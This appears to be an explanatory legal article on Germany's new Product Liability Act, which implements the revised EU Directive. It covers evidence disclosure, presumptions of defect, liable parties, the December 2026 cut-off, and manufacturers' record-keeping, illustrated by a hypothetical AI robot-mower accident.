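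The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal, which was already in trouble. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) reports the official reason, "no foreseeable agreement", and notes that the announcement followed a speech in Paris in which US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

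The withdrawal therefore removes half of what alarmed Klindt. Wagner approves of it, and had argued earlier that German equality law already deals well with discrimination by AI. The result is still uneven, because someone injured by a defective AI product can use Article 9, but a company whose delivery van is destroyed by the same product cannot, since the Directive does not cover property used only for work.

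### The mower manufacturer receives a request

Suppose the parents sue the manufacturer and ask for the mower's logs, the training records of the software that detects people, and the update history. They present a medical report, photographs of the wheel tracks, and a statement from a neighbour who saw that the mower did not stop. This evidence should make their claim plausible.

A request for the logs from that afternoon and the update history is easy to justify. A request for the training records is harder to justify, because the complete data could be valuable to a competitor and most of it has nothing to do with the accident. A court might limit disclosure to the tests on recognising small children, restrict who may read them, and require a readable timeline instead of raw log files. The manufacturer can also ask for a video that the parents took on their phone. National law determines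 whether it can obtain data from the mower's owner, who is not a party to the case.

If the manufacturer complies, the records might show that the camera registered the child, that the software classified her as a shrub, and that the manufacturer never sent out the 2029 update. The parents could then prove the defect directly, and the court would presume the causal link, because a mower that fails to recognise people typically causes this kind of injury. The records might instead show that someone had switched off the detection, which could help the manufacturer avoid liability.

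They might also show only that the mower kept going, with no one able to explain why. The parents could then turn to Article 10(4), which would not require them to explain the neural network. They would still have to show that a defect was likely, for instance with test results in which the software often missed small children.

Article 9 requires a manufacturer to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so a manufacturer that kept no logs has none to disclose. This could reward companies for recording as little as possible. Under Recital 46, however, a court should presume a defect if a product lacks a recording device required by law.

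If the manufacturer has the records and refuses to hand them over, the court presumes that the mower was defective. The parents must still prove the injury and the causal link. Article 10(3) may help them prove the link, but it requires an "established" defect, and the Directive does not make clear whether a presumed defect is enough. A refusal also leaves it unclear exactly what was wrong with the mower, but that should matter little here, because almost any defect that lets a mower drive into a child would explain the injury.

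The manufacturer may try to rebut the presumption, but its best evidence will probably be in the files it has withheld. For example, it would have to produce the update history to argue that the owner ignored the 2029 update.

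## What does the German law require, and what should manufacturers prepare?

A German court would hear the parents' claim against the mower manufacturer under the new Product Liability Act, which replaces the Act of 1989. The Federal Ministry of Justice presented a first draft on 11 September 2025, according to DIHK's *Product liability extended*. The cabinet adopted a bill on 17 December, according to the law firm McDermott's client note *Key changes in the revised German Product Liability Act* (2026). The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, gave its opinion in January 2026, and the government sent the bill to the Bundestag on 25 February as paper 21/4297. The Bundestag held the first reading on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026), and its Legal Affairs Committee heard experts on 13 April.

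The vote came six months later. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced on the Bundestag's website that it was scheduled for 8 October. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* confirmed the next day that the Bundestag had passed the Act that week. The Act may differ in places from the government's text, because the committee had put its own recommendation to the plenary and such a recommendation can change a bill.

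A German act also takes effect only after publication in the Federal Law Gazette. No gazette reference had been found by 5 December 2026, but Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reported on 1 December that the new rules would apply from 9 December. Austria is further behind. Its draft was open for comment until 12 November, and on 4 December Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, found that the government had not sent a bill to parliament. A manufacturer that sells in both countries may therefore temporarily face different rules for the same product.

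### Where Germany put the disclosure rule

In 2024 Noerr asked whether the rules on disclosure of evidence would go into the Code of Civil Procedure or the Product Liability Act. The second option would follow the model of section 33g of the competition act, which covers claims against cartels. The government chose the Product Liability Act, and its bill deals with disclosure in section 19 and the presumptions in section 20.

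Section 33g of the competition act gives an injured party a right to evidence that it can pursue separately, whereas section 19 only lets a claimant who has already sued for damages ask the court to order disclosure. Section 19 therefore does not provide the pre-lawsuit right to information that Methmann wanted.

This choice also limits the intrusion into civil procedure that Klindt feared. The general rule in section 142 of the Code is unchanged and still applies to disputes over, for example, a software licence or an unpaid invoice.

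Germany had little freedom on the substance because the Directive fully harmonises the law. A member state may be neither stricter nor more lenient unless the Directive allows it. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Germany could have restricted this defence for certain types of product, but the bill keeps it for all except approved products containing genetically modified organisms.

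DIHK (2025) complained that the ministry draft went beyond EU law in scope and left procedural options unused. If the draft did go beyond EU law, it breached the Directive, because full harmonisation also forbids member states from giving claimants more protection than the Directive does. The complaint about procedure was more useful to industry, since member states have some discretion in how their courts protect trade secrets.

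In her opinion for the hearing, *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, Wendehorst (2026) observes that the bill aims to transpose the Directive one-to-one but considerably changes its structure and wording. For example, section 7 lists eight circumstances for judging a defect where the Directive lists nine, because the bill puts the relevant date in a separate section. The Directive's wording still guides the courts, so a lawyer who reads only the German statute may miss something.

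### Trade secrets and paperwork at the hearing

Section 19 of the bill protects confidential material using rules from the Trade Secrets Act of 2019. The court may classify information as secret at a party's reasoned request or on its own initiative. Everyone involved in the case must then keep it confidential, and the court can fine violators up to €100,000. The court may also restrict access to a few people, who must include the lawyers and at least one person from each party.

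That last condition is why Kulaga, representing industry, and Wagner, an academic, both asked for an in-camera procedure. German law already covers part of Kulaga's example of a competitor that secretly funds a collective claim. Since 2023, a representative action has been inadmissible if a competitor of the defendant finances it, and the association that sues must tell the court where its money comes from. A competitor could still secretly fund an individual claimant.

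Other associations had similar worries. heise online's *Update for liability law* reports that ZVEI and VDMA, which represent the electrical and mechanical engineering industries, feared their members would have to reveal source code and design data. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) complains in its entry in the Lobbyregister (2026), the Bundestag's register of lobbying, that the reform tilts a balanced system against industry. Klindt made the same argument in 2022. The BDI now wants courts to read the new rules narrowly, but the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over their meaning.

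DIHK also argued in March 2026 that companies would have to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing for information. The government expects no change in businesses' general compliance costs, but estimates that disclosure in court will cost companies about €26,000 a year nationwide. A single dispute over a self-driving car's software could cost more than that. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the records that careful companies will keep in case someone sues, which was DIHK's main concern.

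### Who is liable besides the manufacturer?

The old Act already covered importers and, as a last resort, suppliers. The bill adds authorised representatives, fulfilment service providers and some online platforms, mainly so that an injured person has someone to sue in the EU.

| Who | When they are liable under the bill |
|---|---|
| Company that puts its own name or brand on the product | Always, as a manufacturer |
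| Maker of a component, or provider of a connected digital service | If the component or service makes the product defective and the manufacturer agreed to its integration |
| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider | If, in addition, there is no importer or representative in the EU |
| Supplier, such as a shop | If the claimant can find none of these in the EU and the supplier does not name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
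| Online platform | As for a supplier, if consumers can buy from businesses there and an average consumer would think that the platform itself supplies the product |

Suppose a manufacturer in Shenzhen sells the robot mower directly to German consumers through a website, and a company in Leipzig stores and ships it. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, the Leipzig company is liable for the child's injury as if it had made the mower. A parcel service that only delivers the mower does not take on this liability.

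The authorised-representative model will probably survive, although Noerr doubted in a 2022 note that it had a future. The doubt is understandable, because a representative often earns a modest fee for keeping documents and answering letters from authorities, and would now be liable for all the damage a product causes. But fulfilment service providers escape liability if there is a representative in the EU, so they have good reason to insist on one. Representatives are more likely to raise their fees, demand proof of insurance and turn down risky products than to disappear.

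### The money, and the cut-off date

Suppose a manufacturer delivers one mower to a dealer in Germany on 7 December 2026 and an identical one on 10 December. Both catch fire in 2027, and each destroys garden furniture worth €1,200. The old Act applies to the first mower, so its owner bears the first €500 and receives €700. The owner of the second receives the full €1,200. If the furniture were worth €400, the first owner would receive nothing.

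Which law applies to the mower depends on when it came onto the market, not on when it was produced or when the customer bought it. Under section 6 of the bill, a product comes onto the market when someone first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of business, and delivery to a dealer is enough. Under section 23, the old Act continues to apply to everything that reached the market by 8 December 2026. Shops will therefore sell identical products under two different regimes for some time.

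For cloud software the date is harder to determine. If a provider launched its service in 2025 and gained a subscriber in 2027, the bill doesn't specify whether that subscriber receives a new product. An old product may also come under the new Act after a substantial modification.

The old Act also capped liability for personal injury at €85 million for all damage caused by the same defect. If a defect injured 200 people who each lost €500,000, their losses would total €100 million, and the old Act would reduce each payment proportionally to €425,000. Under the new Act, each person would receive the full €500,000.

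The deductible and the cap applied only to strict liability, not to fault-based claims under section 823. Their abolition therefore matters most when a manufacturer can show that it was not at fault, or when a loss is too small to justify a dispute about fault.

Two further changes extend what people can claim. The old Act covered damaged property only if it was of a type normally meant for private use and the owner mainly used it privately. The new rule excludes only property used exclusively for work, so a laptop used mostly for work is now covered. The rule for data is stricter. The laptop's owner can claim for lost family photos but not for lost business files. Under section 14 of the bill, the owner can demand the cost of restoring the photos and does not have to let the manufacturer attempt the repair.

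### Will there be more claims?

Klindt observed in 2022 that end users rarely claimed damages, while recalls had multiplied. That was under the old law, when the deductible ruled out small property claims, strict liability did not cover data, and many injured people could not prove a defect in software. All three obstacles are now gone or smaller.

Recalls may also lead to claims, because thousands of owners and their lawyers learn that something may be wrong, even though a recall doesn't prove a defect. But the Act doesn't require the manufacturer to pay for repairing or replacing the product itself, so much of the cost of recalls remains outside strict liability.

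BVMed's *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a talk for medical technology companies, lists representative actions and litigation funding among the factors behind future claims. In a representative action, a consumer association sues on behalf of many consumers and can obtain payment for them. German law requires the consumers' claims to be essentially alike. Claims for serious injuries rarely are, because medical costs and lost income differ from victim to victim.

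A faulty software update is better suited to a collective action. If an update deletes private photos on 40,000 devices and recovery costs €150 per device, the total damage is €6 million. Hardly anyone would sue over €150, but an association might sue on behalf of everyone affected. Litigation funders have less to gain, because they may receive at most 10 per cent of what the defendant pays in such an action.

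Insurers are the other likely claimants, and Klindt's remark about end users omits them. After an accident with a self-driving car, the motor insurer can pay the victim and then recover the money from the car's manufacturer or from the provider of a failed navigation service. The explanatory part of the bill describes this case. Health insurers already bring similar claims, including the German pacemaker cases on which the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2015. An insurer sees many similar accidents, can afford experts and does not give up just because a lawsuit takes four years.

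So trials brought by individual victims will probably increase only moderately, while insurers' claims and mass claims for small losses will probably grow faster. But industry's mistaken forecast in 1985 is a reason for caution.

The public database that Klindt welcomed will be incomplete. Section 22 of the bill requires appeal courts to publish their final judgments online in anonymised form, at an estimated cost of €34,000 a year, but it doesn't cover first-instance judgments or settlements. A manufacturer with a weak case can settle before an appeal court decides, so the published judgments may make manufacturers look more successful than they are. The first judgments will also take years to appear, because a product from after the cut-off date must be involved in an accident and the case must then go through two levels of court.

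### What manufacturers should prepare

Klindt's signed texts contain no checklist for the new Act. His remarks on contracts and warnings come closest to practical advice. Most preparation follows from the law itself. *Expanded product liability from the end of 2026* (2025), a note by the law firm CMS, adds that the new rules on evidence make it necessary to review internal processes.

The Act contains no general duty to keep design and training records, but a manufacturer without them will struggle to rebut a presumption. For an AI product, the useful records are the original risk assessment, including the kinds of learning the manufacturer foresaw, the safety tests for each version, a description of the training data, and the reasons for releasing the product despite known weaknesses. Claims normally expire ten years after the product came onto the market, or 25 years if an injury takes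 a long time to show. If the last unit reaches the market in 2030, a company should keep its safety file until at least 2040, and until at least 2055 if the product could cause such an injury.

A company must give reasons when it asks a court to protect a trade secret, which is easier if it has already recorded what is secret and why. It should also keep safety tests separate from source code so that it can hand over the tests alone.

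According to heise online, the digital industry association Bitkom criticised the unclear periods of liability for software updates. The criticism is fair, since the bill gives no number of years. A company should plan updates for as long as people are likely to use the product, and log when it offered each update and whether the device installed it. An announced end of support is useful evidence of what customers could expect, but relying on it is risky while the company can still repair a dangerous product remotely.

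The manufacturer and the maker of a defective component are each liable to the injured person for the whole damage, so their contract only determines how they share the loss afterwards. The contract should require the supplier to provide security updates, keep test results and hand them over quickly when a court orders disclosure. If a component is free software written by volunteers, the manufacturer has nobody to share the loss with under the Act and should test it with that in mind.

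Without the €85 million cap, large manufacturers need to check whether their insurance cover is still high enough. The cap gave small manufacturers little protection, because a company with €5 million of cover would have been insolvent long before its liability reached the cap. Every manufacturer should check whether its policy covers lost data, damage from a faulty or missing update, and attacks through a security hole. German policies often treat all damage from the same defect as a single event, so one bad update could use up the whole sum insured.

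The Act has no exemption for small companies that sell software. A developer working alone who sells an app is its manufacturer and has the same unlimited liability as a carmaker. Januschewsky thinks the Act matters more than the EU's AI Act to small firms that build their own software.
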